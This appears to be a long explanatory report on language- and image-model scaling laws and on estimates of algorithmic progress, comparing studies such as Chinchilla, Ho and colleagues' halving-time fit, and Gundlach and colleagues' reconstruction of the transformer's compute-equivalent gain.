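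Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a developer with more compute should spend most of it on a larger model. With ten times the compute, the model should grow about 5.5-fold and the training data only 1.8-fold. Developers largely followed this advice. Hoffmann and colleagues list four large models from 2020 and 2021 that trained on about 300 billion tokens each, although their sizes ranged from 175 billion to 530 billion parameters.

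Hoffmann and colleagues then trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated how best to divide compute between parameters and data in three ways: from the lowest loss at each point along the training runs, from groups of models with equal compute budgets, and by fitting the formula above. All three methods suggested that parameters and data should grow at nearly the same rate, each roughly with the square root of compute. If compute grows 4 to 5 times a year, data should therefore grow 2.0 to 2.2 times a year, which fits the growth of training sets.

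DeepMind tested the result against Gopher, its earlier model, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues predicted that the best model for the same compute would have 40 to 70 billion parameters, and they trained Chinchilla with 70 billion. On a standard set of Wikipedia articles, Chinchilla's perplexity was 7.16 and Gopher's was 7.75, a difference of 0.08 in loss. The formula predicts a difference of 0.06 on DeepMind's training text. Part of the measured difference may have other causes, because DeepMind also changed the method for adjusting parameters during training, which helped in a smaller test, and Chinchilla's larger training set may have contained more of the test articles.

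Three differences explain most of the disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues:

- **The learning rate.** This is the size of each adjustment to the parameters, and developers normally reduce it towards the end of training. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for every model and read off the loss along the way. A model partway through had not yet had its small final adjustments, so its loss was higher than that of a model whose schedule ended there. Short runs looked worse than they were, which made long runs look necessary even on small budgets and left model size as the main thing to increase on large ones.
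- **The size of the models.** Many of the 2020 models had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of the 2022 models had more than 500 million. The best size does not follow a perfectly straight line on a logarithmic scale, so small models give a misleading slope.
- **What counts as a parameter.** Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding table, which turns each token into a list of numbers. One of their small models had about 390,000 other parameters but 6.4 million in that table. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, cite a study in which including the table raised the exponent for parameters from 0.135 to 0.366.

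The 2022 constants also have problems. For a 67-billion-parameter model, the fitted formula gives an optimum of 4.1 trillion training tokens, while the other two methods give 1.5 and 1.7 trillion. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reconstructed part of the data to re-examine the fit. Schaeffer and colleagues used that study's code and found a best ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter under three ways of counting parameters. The ratio is thus more reliable than the individual constants. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers now often exceed it deliberately because a small model with extra training is cheaper to run. Llama 3 70B was trained on more than 200 tokens per parameter.

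### Why each step in loss costs a multiple of the compute

If a developer always divides compute between model size and data in the best way, the loss above the floor, L − E, is proportional to C raised to the power −ab/(a + b). With Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, the exponent is −0.15, so ten times the compute removes only about 30 percent of the loss above the floor, and halving that loss takes about 90 times the compute.

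Each equal reduction in loss therefore takes more compute than the last. Chinchilla's predicted loss is about 0.25 above the floor. Reducing that gap to 0.20 takes about 4 times the compute. Each further reduction of 0.05 multiplies the compute again, by 6.5 to reach 0.15, by 14 to reach 0.10 and by 91 to reach 0.05. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, these four steps take about one year, 15 months, 21 months and three years.

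A power law thus turns exponential growth in compute into smooth, slowing progress in loss. When compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the loss above the floor falls by about a fifth each year. The formula produces no jump in 2022. Even the 160-fold increase in compute between GPT-2 and GPT-3 would have removed only 54 percent of the loss above the floor with the best division of compute. A sudden change in what people could do with language models would have to come from how ability depends on loss, or from something else outside the formula.

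The formula also implies a limit on how far computing power can make up for scarce data. An infinitely large model would eliminate the A/N^a term but leave B/D^b unchanged. *The data black hole at the center of AI* uses this to argue that unlimited parameters would reduce the data needed for a given loss only about tenfold. The published constants give a factor of 8.6.

### Scaling laws for image models

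Scaling laws also hold for images, but researchers established this for diffusion models only after 2022. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) that loss followed a power law plus a constant for images, video, paired images and text, and mathematics problems. Their models produced an image one token at a time, as the first DALL·E did. The generators that reached the public in 2022 were diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image step by step, so these curves did not apply to them directly.

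*Towards Precise Scaling Laws for Video Diffusion Transformers* (2024) included a test on still images. The researchers used smaller models to predict a loss of 0.6414 for a model with 1.07 billion parameters, and measured 0.6340, an error of 1.2 percent. But they estimated that training could not reduce the loss below 0.6183, and the predicted loss was almost 50 percent further above that minimum than the measured loss was.

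The most thorough study is *Abra* (2026), for which Chickering, Lin and colleagues at Luma AI trained image models with 60 million to 2 billion parameters, using 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOP. The loss again followed a power law, and parameters and data should again grow at the same rate. The best ratio, however, was about 200 image tokens per parameter, ten times the figure for language models. Liang and others had earlier concluded that model size should grow faster than data, but they fitted their curves below 10¹⁹ FLOP. Like Kaplan and colleagues, they extrapolated from small runs and favoured models that were too large for their data.

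Loss is also a less useful target for images. Chickering and colleagues measured how closely generated images resembled real ones and how well they matched their captions. Each measure improved along its own power law, but the best balance between model size and data differed between measures, so they concluded that no single measure can define the best use of compute. No scaling law for diffusion models existed in 2022, so nobody could have used one to predict when good image generators would arrive.

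### How accurate the laws are

Scaling laws predict a model's loss well when its training run resembles the smaller runs used to fit the law. In the largest recent test, *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a law to models of particle collisions and then trained five larger ones with up to 113 times as much compute. The predicted losses were off by 0.26 percent on average and 0.66 percent at most. For language models, *InfoLaw* (2026) added the quality and repetition of the training text to the formula and predicted the loss of models with up to 7 billion parameters to within 0.96 percent.

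A one percent error is less impressive than it sounds, because the floor makes up most of the loss. For a model like Chinchilla, one percent of the loss is about 8 percent of the part above the floor. That is equivalent to a 1.6-fold difference in compute, or about four months of growth at 4.5-fold a year. A forecaster could therefore have estimated, to within a few months, when models would reach a particular loss, provided that compute and training methods stayed on trend.

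*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) shows that uncertainty about the exponent makes a forecast less precise the further the planned run is from the test runs, and that a change in the data or training method can shift the curve itself. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) finds that scaling laws hold even for models with a few million parameters if researchers tune each one carefully, but still advises caution in extrapolating from such small models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a scaling law as a local description of the data rather than a universal theorem.

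A single average can also hide large differences between subjects. In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained 255 language models with 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP and tested them on exam questions. In one series, loss on science and mathematics questions fell from 2.45 to 1.56, while loss on humanities questions started at 3.16 and was on course to reach 1.61. The same increase in compute would therefore reduce loss much more in the humanities. Compute explained 28 percent of the variation in loss on these questions in the usual multiple-choice format, and 68 percent when the models had to predict the full text of the answer.

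## Measuring the rate of algorithmic progress

A scaling law describes what one training method achieves as compute and data grow. Researchers were also improving the methods, so reaching the same loss took less compute in 2022 than in 2018. Algorithmic progress is this fall in the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance. If that requirement halved at regular intervals over many years, AI would have an algorithmic Moore's law, and its gains would multiply those from growth in compute.

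The compute-equivalent gain expresses an improvement in methods as a multiple of training compute. A method that reaches the old method's loss with half the compute has a gain of 2. A training run's effective compute is its actual compute multiplied by all the gains since a reference year. For example, a run of 10²³ FLOP with methods 25 times as efficient as those of 2012 has an effective compute of 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is what a developer with 2012 methods would have needed to reach the same loss.

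The definition is ambiguous. According to *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024), progress between 2020 and 2024 could mean either the extra compute that 2020 methods would need to match a 2024 model, or the compute that 2024 methods save in matching a 2020 model. The two measures agree only if the new methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale. The second is much easier to observe, because developers often reproduce old results with less compute but rarely spend large sums on outdated methods.

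### Precedents outside machine learning

Linear programming finds the best plan under fixed constraints, such as the cheapest delivery schedule, and for decades companies have sold software that does this. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) reanalysed a test of successive releases of such software on 1,892 real problems, all of a harder type in which some quantities must be whole numbers. On the same hardware, speed doubled about every 13 months for 21 years, a gain of nearly 700,000-fold, compared with about 1,500-fold from Moore's law. The chief executive of a company that sells such software designed and ran the test, and so had a reason to show fast progress.

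The pace later slowed. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) cites a comparison of software from about 2001 and 2020. Better algorithms made whole-number problems 50 times faster to solve, a doubling every three and a half years, and ordinary linear programs 9 times faster, a doubling every six years. Hardware improved 20-fold over the same period.

Progress on other problems is similarly varied. One team tested SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to make a logical formula true, by running 2019 software on 1999 hardware and software from the early 2000s on 2019 hardware. Both combinations solved a similar number of problems, so two decades of better algorithms had helped about as much as two decades of better chips. Sherry and Thompson surveyed more than 100 families of algorithms. For problems with a million elements, between 30 and 43 percent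 of the families had improved faster than hardware, while many had hardly improved at all. In a 2013 survey that included chess, Go and physics simulations, Grace found algorithmic gains 50 to 100 percent as large as those from hardware, but advised treating the figures as optimistic because people tend to measure problems on which progress is fast and easy to see. The same caution applies to measurements of language and image models, whose progress has also been fast and easy to see.

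### Retraining image classifiers

Hernandez and Brown, both at OpenAI, applied the same idea to neural networks. They set the target at the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier, whose five best guesses included the right label for 79.1 percent of test photographs. They then trained later networks from scratch, mostly with public code, and counted the FLOP each had used when it reached the target. Between 2012 and 2019 the compute needed fell 44-fold, halving every 16 months. Moore's law would have given an 11-fold improvement over the same period.

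Newer networks saved compute partly by learning more from each pass through the training photographs. GoogLeNet (2014) used 2.6 times as many FLOP per pass as AlexNet but needed 1/11 as many passes, which cut total compute 4.3-fold. EfficientNet (2019) needed half as many FLOP per pass as AlexNet and 1/22 as many passes.

Small choices changed the measured gain considerably. AlexNet reached 99.6 percent of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if its designers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. For the later networks, Hernandez and Brown replaced a learning rate that dropped in steps with one that declined smoothly, which often raised the measured efficiency two- to fourfold. The rate of progress hardly depended on the target accuracy, however. At the accuracy of ResNet-50, a much better classifier than AlexNet, the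 halving time was 17 months.

The rate of algorithmic progress varied greatly by task. For translation, the compute needed to match a 2014 system fell 61-fold in three years, halving about every six months. Progress was even faster in the games Go and Dota, but each of those figures came from a single research group improving its own system over a year or less.

Hernandez and Brown thought their approach probably understated algorithmic progress, because it measures gains only after a system has first reached the target performance. AlexNet did something no earlier system had done, and nobody knows how much compute the older methods would have needed to match it. Hernandez and Brown suggested that new abilities might represent gains of 100-fold or more that their measurements left out. The same omission matters for 2022, because earlier systems could not produce ChatGPT's fluent conversation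 or Midjourney's pictures.

To estimate effective compute, Hernandez and Brown multiplied the 300,000-fold growth of the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018 by the 25-fold saving they had measured up to 2018, which gave a 7.5-million-fold increase. They called this estimate speculative. It applies a saving measured at AlexNet's level of performance to runs hundreds of thousands of times larger.

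*Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a later study by Epoch AI, found a faster rate for image classifiers. It fitted a scaling law to a hundred of them and estimated a halving time of nine months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) lists the 95 percent interval for that estimate as 4 to 25 months, which includes the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown found.

### Adding time to the scaling law

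Retraining a decade of language models would cost too much, so Ho and colleagues worked from published results. They collected more than 400 language models with scores on three standard collections of text, and had enough information to use 231 of them, dating from 2012 to 2023. They then assumed that better methods make every parameter and every training token worth more, by a constant percentage each year. This adds a time term to Hoffmann and colleagues' formula:

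L = E + A/(N·e^(gt))^a + B/(D·e^(ht))^b

- t is the number of years since a reference date.
- g is the yearly growth rate in the value of a parameter.
- h is the yearly growth rate in the value of a token.
- The other symbols keep their earlier meanings.

Training compute is 6ND, so effective compute is 6ND·e^((g + h)t), and the compute needed to reach a fixed loss halves every ln 2/(g + h) years. The fit gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This makes g + h about 0.99, so the compute needed falls by a factor of e^0.99, or about 2.7, each year. The interval corresponds to a yearly factor of 1.8 to 6.3.

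Ho and colleagues tested how well about 90 versions of the formula predicted models left out of the fit. The ten best versions gave a median halving time of 7.8 months. Their preferred version dropped E because they could not estimate it from the data, but putting it back hardly changed the result.

When the study appeared at the NeurIPS conference, the estimated halving time was still about eight months, but the interval had widened to between 2 and 22 months. Its label had also changed from 95 to 90 percent, which on its own should have narrowed it. The new interval implies that the compute required plausibly falls by between 1.5-fold and 64-fold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* attributes the change to a recalculation with updated data.

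Extrapolated over 2014 to 2023, the 8.4-month figure implies that better methods had the same effect as about 22,000 times more compute. Actual training compute grew roughly a million-fold over the same years, and this growth accounts for nearly 60 percent of the doublings in effective compute. However, the 22,000 figure comes from compounding the fitted rate, and Ho and colleagues did not observe a compute saving of even 10,000-fold in their data.

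That rate is also a residual, the improvement left after the formula accounts for size and data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares it to economists' measure of productivity, the growth that labour and capital do not explain. A residual includes the effects of anything else that changed. Ho and colleagues could not separate better use of data from better data, and they acknowledged that researchers may have gradually adopted more favourable ways of scoring their models.

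Compute also increased at the same time as methods improved. When almost every new model is both larger than the last and built with newer methods, the data contains few cases in which only one changed, so a statistical fit cannot reliably separate their effects.

Ho and colleagues acknowledged this difficulty, but Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, pointed out another. The formula treats all developers' methods as equally good on a given date. In fact, some developers have better methods than others, and each decides how much data and compute to use after seeing how its methods perform in small tests. If developers with better methods also use more data, the fit attributes some of the methods' gains to data and understates algorithmic progress. If they use less data because they can lead without more, the fit underestimates the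 effect of data and overstates algorithmic progress. Whitfill simulated both cases with a true rate of 45 percent a year. A correlation of 0.5 between data and the quality of methods gave an estimate of 16.5 percent, and −0.5 gave 93 percent.

According to *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. Improvements shared by all developers amounted to only 7.5-fold (about three doublings), while compute at the frontier grew almost 5,000-fold (about twelve doublings).

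One comparison suggests that Ho and colleagues' rate is too high. They estimated the exponent for data, b, at about 0.04, but experiments that kept the methods fixed gave 0.28 in Hoffmann and colleagues' own fit and about 0.37 when other researchers re-examined it. Ho and colleagues' fit expresses each year's fall in loss as an equivalent amount of data, so a smaller exponent means that more data is needed to match the same fall, which inflates the rate. Whitfill divided 0.37 by 0.04 to get a first estimate that algorithmic progress was overstated about ninefold, which would lengthen the halving time from eight months to more than six years. With an exponent of 0.28, the overstatement would be sevenfold.

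Whitfill warned that the exponents could differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the size of the models in their data. Still, Epoch AI's article, whose author also worked on the 2024 study, called the argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". To address the problem, Whitfill proposes experiments in which researchers choose the compute independently of the methods.

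### Comparing models by benchmark scores

Families of models that share a training recipe and differ only in size come close to such an experiment, because any difference in ability must come from compute and data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses these families to estimate algorithmic progress from benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models.

Most benchmarks become too easy within a year or two, so Ho, Denain and colleagues first had to link old tests to new ones. They assumed that a model's score depends on the gap between its capability and the test's difficulty, and estimated both from 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks. GPT-4 came out at 1.60 on the resulting scale and GPT-5 at 2.65. They then related capability to training compute:

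capability = k × ln(FLOP) + q

- k measures how much capability rises when compute grows and the methods stay the same.
- q measures the quality of the methods.

The estimate of k came from three Meta model families, LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models in each. It averaged 0.168, so ten times the compute raised capability by about 0.39. Among models that were the most capable at release, q rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

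The estimate depends heavily on k. Using LLaMA 2 alone gives a 4-fold fall a year, while using LLaMA 3.1 alone gives a 20-fold fall. Ho, Denain and colleagues could not explain why the LLaMA 3.1 models gained so much less from extra compute. Allowing for this and for errors in the trend, they put the range at 1 to 50, where 1 would mean no algorithmic progress. Their central estimate rose to 9-fold when they followed the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models. The approach avoids confusing compute with methods, but it assumes that twelve models from one company represent the whole industry.

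*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) applied a similar method to a more practical measure, the length of the software tasks that AI agents complete half of the time, based on how long a person takes to do them. This length doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Within two model families, Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, ten times the compute lengthened the tasks only about 2.8-fold, so compute grew too slowly to explain the whole trend. The remainder implies that methods improved about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95 percent interval of 2 to 37. Unlike Ho and colleagues' figure, this one includes gains from post-training.

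### Catch-up progress

Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to repeat an earlier result, as in Hernandez and Brown's AlexNet measurement. Catch-up progress determines how soon smaller developers can copy a leading model. It can differ from frontier progress, which is the improvement that better methods bring to the leading models at a given amount of compute. Catching up should usually be easier, because followers know that the result is possible and can train a small model on text written by a larger one, a technique called distillation.

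*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) measures how fast the training compute needed to reach a given capability level fell among models released between 2023 and 2025. Scher scored capability with an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of several levels on the index, Scher found the models that had set a new record for reaching it with the least training compute, then fitted a line through those records to get the yearly fall. The median across levels was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was 57-fold, rounded to 60 in the title.

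A critic replied that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3 drove the result. The critic argued that both had reached their scores by using a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, which made the next model look remarkably efficient. When Scher repeated the analysis without those two models, the average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic accepted that they were not the main cause.

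The method is still unreliable, because its rates for single levels ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. Grok 3 was the first model to reach the level with the fastest fall, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with much less compute. A week is too little time to invent methods that would explain the difference. Even without Grok 3, the rate at that level was more than 3,000-fold a year. Epoch AI gives a more extreme example, in which GPT-5 matched Grok 4 a month later with a fifth of the compute. If that pace continued for a year, the compute needed would fall more than 200-million-fold.

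Several other things push up catch-up estimates. The compute count for a distilled model leaves out the compute used by the larger model that wrote its training text. Developers increasingly tune models to benchmarks. Newer models also reason at length before they answer, which moves some of the computing from training to use. Scher's best guess, after weighing other studies, was 20-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200.

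Roodman (2026) calculated in *The plunging price of thought* that the price of using AI at a fixed level of performance has also fallen, by 13-fold a year since 2023. Prices also depend on cheaper chips and competition between sellers, so this figure doesn't measure the fall in the compute needed for training.

### How firm the rate is

| Source | Fixed result | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
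|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy | 1.7-fold | None given |
| Epoch AI | Accuracy of image classifiers | 2.5-fold | 1.4 to 8 |
| Ho and colleagues | Loss on standard texts | 2.7-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Length of software tasks | 3.5-fold | 2 to 37 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Combined benchmark capability | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Scher | Level on a benchmark index (catch-up) | 16- to 57-fold | 2 to 200 |

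The ranges are not strictly comparable, since some are 95 percent intervals, Scher's is an 80 percent interval around a best guess of 20-fold, and one spans results from different model families. The estimates also share many weaknesses, so their rough agreement on a fall of several-fold a year is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2- to 6-fold a year, which is close to the interval in Ho and colleagues' preprint and far narrower than the one they published later. Epoch AI's article gives a guess of 10-fold once post-training is included, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50, and notes that the guess might change from day to day.

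Direct comparisons of old and new models suggest that the lower figures are about right. Nanochat, an open program for training small chatbots, can train a model for about $73 that matches GPT-2 on reasoning and knowledge questions. Training GPT-2 in 2019 cost about $43,000. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) attributes roughly 6-fold of this 600-fold fall to cheaper hardware. The other 100-fold, over seven years, is about 1.9-fold a year, and a good part of it probably reflects better training text. Epoch AI similarly compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small model trained with about the same compute. The newer model does much better on a standard set of exam questions, which implies a gain of 2- to 5-fold a year.

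Growing compute may also explain part of the rate of algorithmic progress. Some methods save more compute in larger training runs, so a single invention can keep raising measured efficiency as runs get bigger. Using the experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calculates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months between 2017 and 2025 as compute grew, but would have doubled only about every 13 months if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. To that extent, algorithmic progress is not a separate exponential trend, and it would slow if growth in compute spending slowed.

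There is also no good evidence that the rate of algorithmic progress is steady. Ho and colleagues compared the years before and after several dates and found a clear difference only for 2017, but they had too little data to detect modest changes. A sharper change has appeared recently in the losses OpenAI published for 13 models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on a fixed sample of its own computer code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) shows that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. A straight line through the earlier models would have predicted the later ones badly, though the figures combine extra compute with better methods and so do not isolate algorithmic progress.

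At a halving time of 8.4 months, methods would have become about 12 times as efficient in the thirty months between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The interval in Ho and colleagues' preprint gives a range of 4 to 100 times, and the published interval gives 2.6 to about 33,000 times. They also caution that their method is unreliable over short periods. A forecaster in May 2020 who used Hernandez and Brown's new 16-month figure would have expected less than a fourfold gain. Better methods very probably made ChatGPT arrive sooner, but nobody could have calculated how much sooner from their rate of improvement.

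## Where the algorithmic gains came from

Estimates of algorithmic progress measure its speed but not its causes. If researchers made dozens of small improvements a year, the total would rise smoothly because no single one would matter much. If most of the gain came from two or three inventions, the smooth curve would be an average over rare events, and nobody could have used it to predict when the next one would come. Any compute savings that appear only in large training runs also depend on how much developers spend.

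### What the transformer changed

The transformer is the most likely candidate for a single large invention. Google researchers published the design in 2017, and both GPT-3 and ChatGPT use it. Before then, many leading language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). An LSTM processes a text one token at a time and keeps a running summary, a fixed-length list of numbers that it updates after each token. Anything it retains from the start of a long passage has to fit into that list, and each update has to wait for the one before. For each token, a transformer instead calculates how relevant every earlier token is and combines information from them in proportion to their relevance, an operation called attention. It can therefore use a name at the beginning of a page directly when it processes a word at the end. During training the whole text is already available, so the program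 can do the calculations for all the tokens at once, which suits GPUs. However, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length.

One of the transformer's main practical advantages was that developers could spread a single training run over many chips. Doing so shortens the run without reducing its FLOP, so a compute-equivalent gain, which counts only FLOP, leaves this advantage out.

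### Testing small improvements one at a time

Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, which implies that methods became some 22,000 times as efficient in roughly a decade. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at MIT tried to reproduce that figure by combining the gains from individual changes. They trained a small transformer, changed one component at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss on unseen text.

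They tested five kinds of component:

- the simple function that the network applies between multiplications
- normalisation, which keeps the numbers passing through the network in a steady range
- the code that marks each token's position in the text
- the schedule for the learning rate
- the optimiser, the rule that turns measured errors into adjustments to the parameters

Changes to normalisation and the optimiser saved the most compute, though each saved less than half. Better activation functions and position encodings saved less, and the choice of learning-rate schedule made almost no difference.

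The gains also overlapped. All the changes together, including the move from an LSTM to a transformer, cut the compute needed 7.9-fold, while multiplying their separate gains would give 21.7-fold. Two changes that fix the same weakness probably cannot both deliver their full benefit. Multiplying the gains reported in separate papers would therefore overestimate the total.

Gundlach and colleagues used estimates from earlier work for improvements they could not test well. These were a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only part of the network, about 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens, and at most 3 for better training text. Even with all of these counted in full, the total is only about 76, 290 times smaller than 22,000.

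### Gains that grow with the size of the run

Gundlach and colleagues suspected that the missing gain appears only in larger runs, so they trained three designs at a range of sizes: a modern transformer, an early-style transformer without four of the later refinements, and a plain LSTM. The transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs up to 20.5 million. They tuned the learning rate for each design, subtracted an estimated floor of 1.9 from the loss, and fitted a power law to the best results.

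As compute grew, the two transformers improved at almost the same rate, so the later refinements saved a similar share of compute at every size. The choice between two common optimisers also made a similar proportional difference at every size. The LSTM improved more slowly, needing 7.9 times the transformer's compute to reach a loss 3.4 above the floor and 29 times to reach 2.5 above it. Extrapolating to 2017 training budgets gives a ratio of about 77.

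A short calculation shows why the ratio keeps rising. Suppose that the loss above the floor is proportional to C^(−x) for the transformer and C^(−y) for the LSTM. The factor by which the transformer cuts compute is then proportional to

C^(1 − y/x)

- C is the LSTM's training compute.
- x is the transformer's exponent.
- y is the LSTM's exponent.

If x and y are equal, the transformer saves the same share of compute at every scale. If x is larger, the saving grows with compute as long as the power laws hold, so the transformer's compute-equivalent gain depends on how much compute is used.

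Dividing compute better between model size and data also helps larger runs more, because the split Kaplan and colleagues recommended in 2020 was close to right only for small models. Ho and colleagues calculate that the corrected split, used for Chinchilla, cuts the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of 2 to 4 in the largest language models.

By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, OpenAI could have matched GPT-3's predicted loss of 2.00 with less compute by changing only the number of parameters and training tokens. A model with 32 billion parameters trained on 640 billion tokens would have needed about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, and GPT-3 used about 2.6 times as much.

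Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated all the gains to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their estimate of the compute used to train a typical notable model in 2023. The largest training runs of the time used far more.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of the doublings |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to a transformer sized on the 2020 advice | 352 | 72% |
| Better division of compute between size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
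| All other changes, including mixture of experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total, allowing for rounding | 3,360 | 100% |

Because the factors multiply, each factor's share is its fraction of the total number of doublings. By this measure, two inventions account for 88 percent of the reconstructed gain. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better training text and tokens, errors in their exponents, or many small inventions could explain the difference.

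### How far the reconstruction can be trusted

The reconstruction depends on a very long extrapolation. At the usual 20 training tokens per parameter, a model with 29 million parameters uses about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so reaching 1.3 × 10²² means extending the curves by five powers of ten. The models were also poor at prediction. With the floor added back, the two target losses are 5.3 and 4.4, equivalent to choosing among about 200 and 80 equally likely tokens. Nobody knows whether the curves stay straight up to models that write fluently.

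To see how much an error in the exponents would matter, Gundlach and colleagues widened and narrowed the gap between the two curves by 25 percent. The two inventions still accounted for most of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The exact factors are less certain, and the factor of 352 in particular could be far too high or too low.

The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage because developers spent years learning how to scale transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. Better tuning of LSTMs might narrow the gap. An earlier study of speech models found that transformers improved faster with compute than LSTMs did, but several others found little difference in the exponents between designs. Ho and colleagues cite work in which LSTMs were more efficient than transformers at small scales, which suggests that the two curves have different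 slopes.

The study also did not experiment with training text, so it may have missed large gains. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison of web datasets in which the newest was about ten times as efficient as older ones, though most of the older ones were within a factor of three of one another.

### Why estimates of the transformer's gain differ

The estimates for the transformer differ enormously at large scales.

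| Study | Comparison | Where the gain applies | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Transformers against all other designs | 10²² FLOP | 6.6 (3.2 to 28) |
| Ho and colleagues | Transformers against all other designs | 10²⁵ FLOP | 7.2 (3.3 to 46) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Transformer against plain LSTM | Loss of 5.3 | 7.9 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Transformer against plain LSTM | Loss of 4.4 | 29 |
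| Gundlach and colleagues | Transformer against plain LSTM | 2017 budgets, extrapolated | about 77 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Early transformer against plain LSTM | 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, extrapolated | 352 |

Ho and colleagues' figures barely change with scale because their formula leaves little room for variation. They had results for 103 transformers and 127 other models, and added a term that multiplies a transformer's predicted loss by a constant, while keeping the same exponents for all designs. They estimated that being a transformer lowers the loss by 4.6 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 3 to 7 percent. That reduction is equivalent to using seven times the compute, and Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gives a similar answer. It predicts a loss of 1.94 for Chinchilla. An older design with a 4.6 percent higher loss would have a loss of 2.03 and would need about eight times the compute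 to match Chinchilla.

Part of the transformer's advantage may also have been counted as steady yearly improvement, because Ho and colleagues assumed a constant rate of improvement and transformers appear only in the later years of their data. Without transformers, they estimated a halving time of 8.8 months, but the 95 percent interval includes no progress at all. Their data therefore cannot show whether the older designs were improving steadily.

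The two groups also compared transformers with different designs. Gundlach and colleagues used a simple one-layer LSTM, which a researcher could have built in 2012. Ho and colleagues used every non-transformer design in their collection, including state space models, which are newer than the transformer. They also did not adjust for passage length, although they expected transformers to have a larger advantage on long passages.

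The experiments are better evidence on whether the gain grows with compute, because the researchers chose the size of each run. Other estimates support a gain of tens of times at the budgets of the late 2010s. Hernandez and Brown found a 61-fold saving in translation between a 2014 system and a 2017 transformer, and Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate of 20 to 50 times at about 10¹⁹ FLOP. (They also cite a 60-fold estimate from Ho and colleagues, who appear to be quoting the same translation result.) Only the extrapolation supports a gain in the hundreds.

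### How much came from scale

Ho and colleagues also estimated how much of the improvement in language models came from scale and how much from better methods. They used a formula to predict the perplexity of an older and a newer model from the number of parameters, the amount of data and how efficiently the methods used each. They then switched these inputs one at a time from the old values to the new. The effect of each switch depends on which inputs have already been switched, so they averaged each input's effect over every possible order. This average is known in game theory as the Shapley value.

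| From | To | Larger models | More data | Better methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network (2012) | LSTM (2016) | 13% | 47% | 41% |
| Simple recurrent network (2012) | GPT-3 | 49% | 32% | 19% |
| LSTM (2016) | Transformer (2018) | 79% | 0% | 21% |
| LSTM (2016) | GPT-3 | 64% | 25% | 11% |
| Transformer (2018) | GPT-2 | 49% | 46% | 5% |
| Transformer (2018) | GPT-3 | 57% | 36% | 7% |

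Ho and colleagues concluded that scale accounted for 60 to 95 percent of the improvement and methods for 5 to 40 percent. The share for methods fell in the later comparisons, probably, they thought, because developers increased compute much faster after GPT-2. They considered it less likely that researchers had run out of ideas, because the measured rate of algorithmic progress did not clearly fall after the transformer appeared.

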